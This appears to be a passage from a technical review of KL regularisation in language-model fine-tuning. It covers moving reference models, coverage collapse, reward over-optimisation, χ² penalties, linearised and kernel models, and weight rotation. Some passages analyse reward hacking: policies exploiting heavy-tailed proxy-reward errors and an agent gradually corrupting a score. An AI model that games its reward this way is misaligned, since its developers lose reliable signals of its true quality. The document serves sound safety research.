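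On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the moving anchor raised average accuracy over six mathematics test sets from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%. It also raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, which is some evidence against a loss of variety. Zhang and Ba found that training all the weights required a small positive β to prevent collapse, whereas Lambert describes an OLMo-2 run without a penalty.

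### Moving references in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference (preferred minus less preferred). Each pair's gradient therefore has weight σ(−m), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.05, the weight falls to 0.1 when the difference between the log-ratios reaches 44 nats, after which the pair has little influence. Setting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero and the weight to 0.5.

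In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) apply such updates to DPO and two related losses, IPO and KTO, and call the results trust-region methods. A soft update mixes the policy into the reference at every step, and a hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. They do this because DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response and moves that probability to text outside the dataset. They suggest that as m grows, the loss becomes too flat to reverse this, and that a new reference restores its curvature.

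Their common soft setting for the Pythia models gives the current policy a weight of 0.6 at each step, so the reference trails the policy by only a step or two, while Zhang and Ba's anchor trails by up to about 1,000 steps. Both methods use a moving average, but they limit the policy very differently.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for response length was:

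| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The fixed-reference figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated, so differences between the two groups' training runs could explain part of the gap. The DPO gains were only about 3 points on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.

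The best update rate also varied. Replacing the reference every 32 steps worked well for Llama 3. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation, replacing it every 64 steps won 30.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 59.6%, while replacing it every 512 steps won slightly more often than it lost.

### Coverage collapse

A fixed reference is meant to preserve what the model can already do, but it can also fail at this. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's coverage as the average over prompts of 1/(probability of an optimal response). This is the expected number of samples needed to find an optimal response, so lower is better.

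Their main negative result concerns policy-gradient training with exact gradients. They construct a problem with one prompt and a starting coverage of at most 6, where sampling a few responses and keeping the best would work well. To stay within ε of the best possible reward, training must first pass through a policy whose coverage is exponentially large in 1/√ε, and the number of steps grows at least in proportion to that coverage. This holds at any strength of the KL(policy‖reference) penalty.

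A simpler case shows how the loss begins. Suppose three responses have these probabilities and rewards, and each has its own logit:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Gradient of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/6 | 1.00 | +0.031 |
| Good | 4/6 | 0.97 | +0.104 |
| Bad | 1/6 | 0.00 | −0.136 |

The gradient for each response's logit is the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.813. The good response is more common, so its logit rises more than three times as fast as the best one's. The best response becomes less likely even though the average reward rises. Once the bad response has nearly disappeared, the best response's only advantage is a reward gap of 0.03, and its low probability makes its gradient even smaller.

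The penalty does little to prevent this because KL(policy‖reference) rises only slightly when the policy loses a behaviour. Removing the best response and spreading its probability proportionally over the others gives a KL of only log(6/5), or 0.18 nats. A larger β would penalize the loss more heavily, but it would also keep the policy from getting within ε of the best reward. The theorem does not cover a penalty on KL(reference‖policy), which would grow without limit as the best response's probability approached zero.

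The proposed remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy and train again with a strong penalty. If each round comes close enough to its exact optimum, the final reward is within β log(2C)/T of the best possible, where C is the starting coverage and T is the number of rounds. For most prompts, the optimal responses also keep at least half their original probability in every round.

To be "close enough", each round must end within 1/(64CT² log(eT)) nats of its target, which is about 0.000008 nats for C = 6 and ten rounds. This tolerance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of rounds, just as the KL from aligned steps grows with the square of their number when F is constant. "Most prompts" means at least 72% of them when T = 10. The guarantee covers only the probability of optimal responses, not other behaviour someone may want to preserve.

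Huang and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps for PPO with resets grows no faster than about 1/ε³. Their proof assumes logits that are exactly linear in the weights, so it has no Jacobian error. They also argue that resets already occur in the Kimi models' training. The loss in that training fits β times the log-ratio between the new policy and the policy that generated the batch to each response's reward minus the average. The policy that generated the batch therefore acts as a reference that moves with training, although Lambert describes these recipes as having no reference policy. The loss also contains an implicit penalty of β² times the square of KL(old‖new).

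### What a reset gives up

At the exact optimum, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), up to normalisation. After t rounds the policy is proportional to reference × exp(t × reward/β), where "reference" means the original model. This is the same policy that a single run with a fixed reference would reach with a coefficient of β/t. In the introduction's example, where only "Sunday" earns a reward of 1, resets with β = 1 give:

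| Rounds | Probability of "Sunday" | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Both KL columns have the new policy as the first argument. The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds about 0.12 nats and sums to 0.49 over all ten rounds. By the last round, the training log would show almost no drift, but the total divergence from the original model is more than nine times that sum.

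A reset therefore replaces a limit on total change with a limit on change per round. β alone no longer determines how far the policy can go, because the number of rounds matters just as much. Long runs can also rotate the main directions of the weight matrices, which makes F from the start of training even less reliable. A trainer who uses resets can still keep the original model and measure KL from it on a sample of prompts, even if the loss doesn't use that model.

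Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that distance from the original model is not harmful in itself if quality improves. That is reasonable for behaviour that the quality measure covers. For other behaviour, such as refusals that neither the reward nor the evaluation tests, resetting the reference model removes a constraint without replacing it.

### Reward against total drift

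How much drift a run can afford depends partly on how reliable its reward is. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with a large reward model in the role of the true objective and smaller models, trained on its labels, as proxies. They set d = √KL(policy‖initial policy) and fitted the true reward as

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score
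- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

with a and b fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps improving while the true reward declines.

If the KL were quadratic, reward would rise in proportion to √KL. When the optimum of the KL-regularised objective is close to the reference model, the reward gain is about Var/β and the KL is about Var/(2β²), where β is the KL penalty coefficient and Var is the variance of the reward under the reference. The gain is therefore about √(2Var) times √KL.

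This proportionality can fail well before any over-optimisation. In the "Sunday" example, where the reward has no error at all, the predicted ratio of gain to √KL is 0.14. The exact optimum gives:

| β | Reward gain | √KL | Gain / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.098 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 0.46 |

When success is rare at the start, each further unit of √KL can produce a larger gain than the last, so a straight line fitted to the early part of a run would underestimate the later gains. The logarithmic curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, where the local theory predicts a finite one.

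Other evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports any particular formula. Lambert describes an experiment in which Yuntao Bai and co-authors split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other reward model. Lambert also notes that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n sampling, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation under every method.

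Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether KL from the original model determines quality in preference training. They varied β for each loss on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL, fixed and moving references gave similar scores. At higher KL, scores peaked higher with moving references and began to fall at a lower KL with fixed ones. How a model reaches a given KL therefore seems to matter, though the evidence comes from a small model, one automatic judge and KL values below about 0.5.

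Researchers agree less on whether a stronger penalty improves quality at the same KL. Gao and co-authors found that it did not improve the true reward at a given KL, and that its effect resembled early stopping. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL but requires more training steps. Experiments with moving references don't settle this, because they change the reference model as well as the strength of the penalty.

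### Heavy-tailed reward error

In these experiments, a high proxy score required enough drift for the damage to show, but with some kinds of reward error, a policy can score highly with almost no drift. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, one whose probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Let the error exceed t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy.

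A policy can copy the reference almost all the time and, with probability 10/t, produce responses with errors above t. For any large t, this adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward.

| Error above | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

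The KL tends to zero as the errors become rarer and larger. If true quality is bounded, average true quality barely changes, because the policy differs from the reference on so few responses. The same argument holds if 10 is replaced with any larger number, so the objective has no maximum for any β above zero. In the closed form from the introduction, the normalising constant Z(x) is infinite.

The result depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, and a large enough β prevents that gain.

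The simplest solution is to bound the reward. Pass-or-fail checks have no extreme values, so this result does not apply to them, although a policy can still exploit a faulty check. A bound helps only if it is close to the ordinary range of rewards. For example, capping rewards at 1,000 would not change the first row of the table.

A better objection is that training may never find such a policy. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that it samples, and a response with probability 10⁻⁹ will almost certainly not appear. The argument proves only that high-scoring, useless policies exist within any KL budget. The danger is greater when training can reach such a policy gradually, for example if an agent can get slightly more reward by slightly corrupting a score, and then refine the method.

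### χ² regularisation

Another option is to use a penalty that rises faster than the KL when the policy promotes rare responses. One such penalty is the χ² divergence from the earlier expansion, which equals the average ratio of policy probability to reference probability over the policy's own samples, minus 1. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, it grows from about 100,000 in the first row to about 100 million in the last, while the KL shrinks.

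χ² also limits how much a reward model's errors can matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference times √(1 + χ²). This gives no protection if the root-mean-square error is infinite, as it is when the error exceeds t with probability t⁻². But it covers the t⁻³ case, where no KL limit helps.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to learning from a fixed set of preferences. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model where it has little data. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, where z is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's, and clips the difference in this term between responses. The amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers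 the policy one hopes to match. For standard methods, it can depend on how well the dataset covers the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

The new term greatly changes the optimum. With a KL penalty, z grows exponentially with reward/β, whereas with z + log z it grows roughly linearly once z is large. In the "Sunday" example with β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.996, and the new rule gives it 0.087. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the new rule's probability to about 0.93.

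This caution is a drawback when the reward is reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training makes it succeed every time. KL(policy‖reference) is then 6.9 nats, while χ² is 999. If a program checks the answers, most of that extra penalty discourages the improvement that training is supposed to produce. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that χ² could be too conservative. They answer that it matches the uncertainty in a learned reward model, but this argument is weaker when the check is reliable.

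χ² also offers little protection for existing behaviour. If the policy drops "Tuesday" altogether, as in the introduction, χ² is only 0.96. Like KL(policy‖reference), it mainly limits what the policy adds.

The 2025 and 2026 papers, which share a first author, recommend nearly opposite treatments of the reference. The 2025 paper assumes that the learned reward is inaccurate outside its data, so it helps to stay close to the source of that data. The 2026 theory assumes that new responses receive correct rewards, so the main risk is that training stalls. This difference does not explain well why moving the reference helps in offline preference training, since those methods never collect new labels.

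A χ² penalty would lose most of its benefit if its reference were reset after every small change. ½χ² and KL are nearly equal for small changes, so the penalty would act almost exactly like a KL penalty of suitable strength. χ² discourages promoting rare responses more strongly than KL does, but this depends on keeping the reference fixed while the probability ratios grow.

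## How well linear models predict fine-tuning

The softmax error has a mathematical bound, but the Jacobian error does not, so only experiments can show how large it is in real fine-tuning. Several groups have tested whether fine-tuning behaves linearly, but they tested different kinds of linearity, some of which have little bearing on the KL.

### The linearised model and its kernel

The linearised model replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

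f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀),

where f gives the logits for input x and J(x) is their Jacobian at θ₀. This model is linear in the weights, but it still depends on x in the complicated way that the network learned in pretraining.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) consists of the inner products between the gradients of different inputs, K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. It determines how much a gradient step on x′ changes the logits for x. When the steps are very small,

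rate of change of f(x) = −Σ K(x, x′) × (gradient of the loss with respect to f(x′)),

where the sum runs over the training examples. K normally changes with the weights, so finding the result requires training the model. If K stays constant, the equation involves only the outputs, and the starting model determines the whole course of training. With squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of K then shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, and the final model has a closed form. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, there is no closed form, but the problem becomes convex.

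Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that K stays constant in infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. A pretrained language model has neither property, so the proof does not cover it.

### Three different claims

Discussions of "linear" fine-tuning often run together three claims:

- The logits are linear in the weights.
- The kernel keeps its direction, although its size may change.
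- The weights move along a nearly straight line during training.

The first can fail even when the other two hold. In the earlier toy model, whose logit is the product of a and b, the parameters can move in a straight line from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The kernel grows from 1 to 5 along the way, but its direction cannot change because it is a single number, a² + b². The linearised model still predicts only half of the logit's rise.

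The fine-tuning path can also curve when the logits are exactly linear in the weights, because the parts of the error along the kernel's large-eigenvalue directions shrink first. A constant kernel K does not guarantee a constant Fisher matrix F, because rotating all the gradients together in weight space preserves their inner products, and therefore K, but rotates F.

None of the three claims makes the KL quadratic, because even exactly linear logits leave the softmax error.

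### Kernel measurements

Sadhika Malladi and co-authors extended kernel theory to pretrained language models in 2022. As Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) recount in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Malladi's team proved that prompt-based fine-tuning, which phrases a task as text to complete, can show kernel behaviour under certain conditions. A meaningful prompt was critical, and some tasks in the team's experiments did not show linear behaviour.

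Later theoretical work often cites this result to justify assuming linearity. For example, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses the linearised model to choose starting values for LoRA's two matrices. It also neglects the product of the changes in those matrices, a term that accounts for half of the logit's rise in the toy model. The method outperformed other LoRA variants on standard language tests, but that is only indirect evidence that the linear model is accurate.

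*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports kernel measurements for two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on financial sentiment analysis. The cosine similarity between the kernel during training and the kernel at the start stayed above 0.99. This similarity is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their norms.

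Dividing by the norms removes any change in overall size, and large eigenvalues can hide changes in small ones. For example, a kernel for two inputs might have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.05.

| Change in the kernel | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Every entry grows fivefold | 1.000 |
| The small eigenvalue falls to zero | 0.999 |
| The small eigenvalue triples | 0.995 |
| Both eigenvectors rotate by 6 degrees | 0.990 |

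A similarity of 0.99 therefore limits how far the main direction can rotate, but barely limits the weaker ones. If every gradient grows by a factor of √5, K and F both grow fivefold. A quadratic estimate that uses the starting F is then a fifth of the correct value for the next small step.

Pingjie Wang and colleagues prove that the starting kernel can approximate training when the similarity is high, provided time is rescaled to account for changes in the kernel's size. At a similarity of 0.99, the error can be up to 14% of the product of the kernel's norm and the loss gradient's norm. In the two-input example, the change along the weaker eigenvector is only 5% of that product, so the error could be nearly three times as large as the change.

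The exact kernel takes too much compute for models of this size, so the method uses the gradient of the sum of all the logits. This adds a cross term for every pair of different logits. The gradients of different logits had similarities below 0.02, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 100,000 cross terms for every term in the exact kernel, so their total is negligible only if they largely cancel.

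Adding training examples selected with the kernel raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while fine-tuning on the specialist data alone raised them by less than one point. Selecting data only requires ranking examples well, so these gains don't show that the kernel predicts the size of fine-tuning changes accurately enough to set a KL budget.

### Keeping the weights close to the start

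Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encourage linear behaviour by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. This is the elastic weight consolidation penalty with every Fisher entry set to 1. Their theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a separately trained linearised model.

Let E be the norm of the initial error on the training data. Let L bound the norm of the output gradients, and M how much they change per unit of distance in weight space, both within a fixed radius of θ₀. The argument has four steps:

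1. The penalty keeps the weights within 2LE/λ of the start. Without it, the bound on the distance grows in proportion to the training time t.
2. The kernel changes by at most 2LM per unit of distance.
3. The two models' outputs can separate only as fast as the kernel's change, the remaining error and the penalty allow.
4. Adding up that separation over time gives

gap ≤ 2L²E(4ME/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

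If λ is at least 2LE divided by the radius, the weights never leave the region where L and M apply. But the bound on the gap still grows with time, so it does not guarantee that the models are close at the end of a long run.

A larger λ does not always tighten the bound either, because the linearised model in the proof is trained without the penalty. Suppose the model is exactly linear, with a single weight that is also its output. The weight starts at 0 and the target is 1. With λ = 2, the penalised model stops at 0.5 while the linearised one reaches 1, and the penalty causes the whole gap.

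The theorem assumes squared loss, for which the loss gradient is twice the error. With cross-entropy, the gradient also passes through the softmax. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that the result should carry over because the KL divergence behaves like squared loss when two outputs are close. This argument relies on a local quadratic approximation, so it is weakest for large changes in the outputs.

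Their experiments used cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser, and applied the penalty only where it did not oppose progress on the task. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). "Distance" is the norm of the weight change.

| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
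|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4% | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

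The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap on both tasks, but it reduced accuracy by 5.1 points on CoLA and 2.3 on SST-2 compared with no penalty. At λ = 10, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, and the gap was still 24% smaller on CoLA and 17% smaller on SST-2.

The gap does not fall steadily as λ rises, and it shrinks much less than the distance. On CoLA, raising λ from 0 to 50 reduced the distance by 71% and the gap by 28%. If the gap were only the second-order error of a linear expansion, it would have fallen by about 91%. Because the two models train separately, the gap can also include differences in where their weights end up.

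The fine-tuned and linearised models disagree substantially even with a strong penalty. The KL between their predictions fell from 0.21 to 0.11 nats on CoLA and from 0.54 to 0.32 on SST-2. For comparison, the KL between a model that is certain of one of two labels and a model that gives each label half the probability is 0.69 nats.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel's eigenvalues to predict how well fine-tuning will work. Their theorem gives lower and upper limits on the final training error, based on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With values they report for one adapter, these limits are about 0.1% and 96% of the squared size of the targets, too wide for a useful forecast. In experiments, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both, was more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty than for choosing which layers to train.

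### Straight lines during reinforcement learning

The third claim, about the path of the weights, has much more evidence from RLVR. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training. In 12 runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) was between 0.73 and 0.87. An SFT run had a median of 0.43.

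Even a weight that takes random steps with no overall direction has an average R² against time of about 0.44, however long the run. The SFT figure is close to that, while the RLVR figures are well above it, which suggests a consistent drift. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the SFT run used a different model and dataset and a learning rate of 10⁻³, at least 100 times higher than in the RLVR runs.

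In a better-controlled test, adding random noise to the SFT signal raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Tianle Wang and colleagues conclude that noisy rewards make the model follow frequent, consistent patterns and average out the rest. The weight paths also stayed fairly straight with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and in a run that started from a base model without SFT.

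Individual gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of change, but that is enough to produce a drift over many steps. With a correlation of 0.03 and steps of equal size, the aligned and random parts of the total change would be equally long after about 1,100 steps.

The paper's theorem assumes that the gradients of log-probability barely change, so it does not establish that the logits are linear. Under that assumption, training keeps moving the weights in the direction of the average gradient of the initially successful responses, at a speed proportional to √(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. This factor stays between 0.5 and 2 while p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the factor grows about 32-fold, so the weights would not move at a constant speed.

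Tianle Wang and colleagues also tracked token log-probabilities on text that the starting model had written for AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, but 27% to 40% of tokens had an R² below 0.7, depending on the run. Because the text is fixed, the test does not cover new kinds of responses that the trained policy writes.

The quadratic approximation can be far off even when a token's log-probability changes almost linearly during fine-tuning. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the logit of the one that starts at probability 0.001 rises steadily by 7. Across eight evenly spaced checkpoints, including the first and last, a line fits that token's log-probability with an R² of 0.995, but the quadratic estimate of KL(reference‖policy) is one-thirtieth of the true value. Most of the divergence comes from the other token, whose log-probability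 falls slowly at first and then much faster, so a line fits it with an R² of only 0.67.

The initial slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero over samples from the reference, so KL(reference‖policy) comes entirely from the log-probabilities' deviations from their initial linear approximations.

Weights and log-probabilities can also change roughly linearly when training is unstable. When Tianle Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, AIME24 accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and training became unstable, but the median R² was still 0.84 for weights and 0.78 for log-probabilities. In other runs, the weights stopped changing linearly near entropy collapse, when the policy concentrates on too few responses. It is unclear whether the loss of linearity comes before or after the collapse.

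### Extrapolating from early checkpoints

Extrapolation tests a linear model more strictly than fitting a line to a finished run, because it has to predict steps that have not happened yet. Tianle Wang and colleagues took the weight change between two checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and continued it in a straight line. Accuracy on AIME24 rose and then fell as they extrapolated further. When they drew the line from the starting weights through those at step 300, accuracy peaked at about step 900. They attribute the later decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with the distance extrapolated.

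Returning to ordinary training between extrapolations reduced this problem. With cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, the model exceeded 0.38 on AIME24 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in the standard run, a 6.1-fold speedup. Reaching 0.40 took 900 real steps with cycles of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, a 1.6-fold reduction from the standard run.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filter out some of the noise before extrapolating. For each weight matrix, their method, RELEX, finds the single direction in weight space that best describes the changes so far. It then fits a line to the distance moved in that direction and extends the line. They call the resulting path rank-1 because the changes at different steps are multiples of one another, though the change in the weight matrix itself can still have high rank.

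They trained three models on the MATH dataset for 500 steps and extrapolated from the first 15–20% of the run. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Full training | RELEX | Two-checkpoint weight extrapolation | Logit extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 36.7 |
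| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 40.7 |

The distance along the main direction fits a line with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices. This alone is weak evidence of a steady drift, because the same procedure applied to a random walk with no drift in millions of dimensions would find a direction that explains about 81% of the squared change, and the distance along it would fit a line with an R² of 0.96. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is much better evidence, since extending a random walk should not improve mathematics scores.

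The shape of the fitted curve also matters. On the smallest model, a line fitted to the first 75 steps gave 70.0% on MATH at step 200 and 71.6% at step 500, while a polynomial gave 17.8% and 0.1%. Wei and colleagues also report continued improvement when extrapolating from the first 50 steps to step 1,000, well beyond the threefold extension at which the simpler method peaked. Noise filtering could explain this longer range, but the models and tests also differed.

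The two groups report different results for extrapolating logits. Wei and colleagues found that it scored below full training on average for all three models. Tianle Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 0.467 on mathematics and code, compared with 0.448 for standard training. They suggest that extrapolation continues the early improvement without the damage that can occur late in training. If so, it scores higher partly because it does not reproduce the result of further training.

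Matching accuracy is also a much weaker result than predicting the policy, because two models can solve the same share of problems while assigning very different probabilities to their responses. Even with a perfect prediction of the logits, a trainer could not estimate the later KL by multiplying an early checkpoint's KL by the square of the extrapolation factor. If an early checkpoint has raised the rare token's logit by 1, and that change is extended sevenfold, the quadratic rule multiplies KL(reference‖policy) by 49 and gives 0.035 nats, while the true value is 0.73 nats.

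### Where linear prediction has been tested

| Test | Models | Tasks | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a linearised model | RoBERTa-base, with LoRA | Grammar and sentiment | Weight changes with norms from 0.28 to 2.5 |
| Direction of the kernel | Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with LoRA | Financial sentiment | Cosine similarity above 0.99 |
| Straightness over time | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, RLVR | Reasoning and instruction following | Learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵; some weights changed by more than 5% |
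| Accuracy of extrapolated models | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, RLVR | Mathematics and code | Mostly 3 to 7 times the observed steps, with some up to 20 times |

The direct comparison with a linearised model therefore covers only a small classifier. The tests on larger models examine the kernel's direction or the path of training, and learning rates above 10⁻⁶ were tried only on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Tianle Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. They leave open whether their results extend to models above 100 billion parameters, PPO with a value network, learned reward models, or training data that changes during the run. None of the results in the table compares ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ with a measured KL.

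## When fine-tuning rotates the main directions of the weights

The weights can follow a nearly straight path during training while the directions to which the model is most sensitive turn. A Fisher matrix computed at the start then assigns high curvature to the wrong directions. Papers on fine-tuning use the word "rotation" for three different things:

- The singular vectors of a weight matrix turn. These are the input and output directions that the matrix connects.
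- The eigenvectors of F turn, which moves the directions of high curvature.
- A learned direction turns, such as the direction in a model's activations or in a LoRA adapter that produces a certain behaviour. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model harmful more generally, track directions of this kind.

Most measurements concern singular vectors, because these require only the weights before and after training, but singular vectors are an imperfect guide to F. For the last layer, F depends on the features h that the earlier layers produce. A change to that layer's weights has no curvature if it acts only on a direction at right angles to h. If training then turns h by 30 degrees towards that direction, the curvature rises to a quarter of the maximum for a change of that size, even if the last layer's singular vectors have not moved.

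Singular vectors can also rotate without changing the model's outputs. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. If fine-tuning rotates the coordinates between the two matrices and undoes that rotation in the output matrix, every output stays the same. The singular vectors in those coordinates can therefore turn by any angle while the KL stays at zero.

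### Principal angles and spectral drift

The singular value decomposition factors a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and each singular value in Σ is the factor by which the matrix scales one input direction. The input directions with the k largest singular values span the principal input subspace, and the corresponding output directions span the principal output subspace.

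Principal angles compare a subspace before and after training. If the columns of U₀ and U₊ are orthonormal bases of the old and new subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊. An angle of 0 means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means one contains a direction orthogonal to all of the other. Spectral drift, ‖σ₊ − σ₀‖ / ‖σ₀‖, measures the relative change in the weights' singular values.

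In the next table, a two-by-two matrix starts with its singular values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training adds 0.05 to each zero.

| Singular values at the start | Gap | Rotation of the leading vector | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.7° | 0.6% |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 22.5° | 2.2% |
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 42.1° | 4.5% |

The weight change is the same in every row, but the leading singular vector rotates more when the second singular value is close to the first. The measured rotation also depends on k, because principal angles don't measure rotation within the subspace. With k = 2, every angle in this example would be zero.

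Singular values are much less sensitive than singular vectors to small changes in the weights. To first order, a change ΔW shifts a singular value only by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ΔW has 4,096 such components out of 16.8 million, so a small random change puts about 0.02% of its squared length into them. Nearly any small change, including noise, therefore rotates the singular vectors while leaving the singular values almost unchanged.

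### From a small KL to a small rotation

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RLVR rotates the principal subspaces very little because each update has a small KL. Their argument has three steps:

1. An update costs at most K nats of KL(new‖old). Under the quadratic approximation, ΔθᵀFΔθ is then at most 2K.
2. Suppose the curvature is at least μ in every direction that the update uses. The length of the update is then at most √(2K/μ), and no single weight matrix can change by more than that.
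3. Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits the sine of the largest principal angle to the size of the change in the matrix divided by γ, the gap between its k-th and (k+1)-th singular values.

Together these give sin(angle) ≤ √(2K/μ)/γ. With K = 0.0001, μ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the matrix can change by at most 0.14 and the sine is at most 0.28, an angle of about 16 degrees. With μ = 0.0001, the bound on the sine is 2.8, which doesn't restrict the angle because a sine can't exceed 1.

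The published bound is also slightly too strong, because it divides by the original gap, which the update can narrow. The strict version subtracts the size of the change from the gap, which raises the limit on the sine of the rotation angle from 0.28 to 0.39, or 23 degrees. A change of size 0.14 can rotate the leading vector of a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.5 until the sine is 0.30, which exceeds the published limit of 0.28.

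A larger problem is that μ can be zero, which makes the bound infinite. This happens if an update uses the rotation between the value and output matrices, because that direction has no curvature. Zhu and colleagues assume that μ is positive in the directions that updates use. They do not measure it, because calculating curvature over long reasoning traces takes too much compute.

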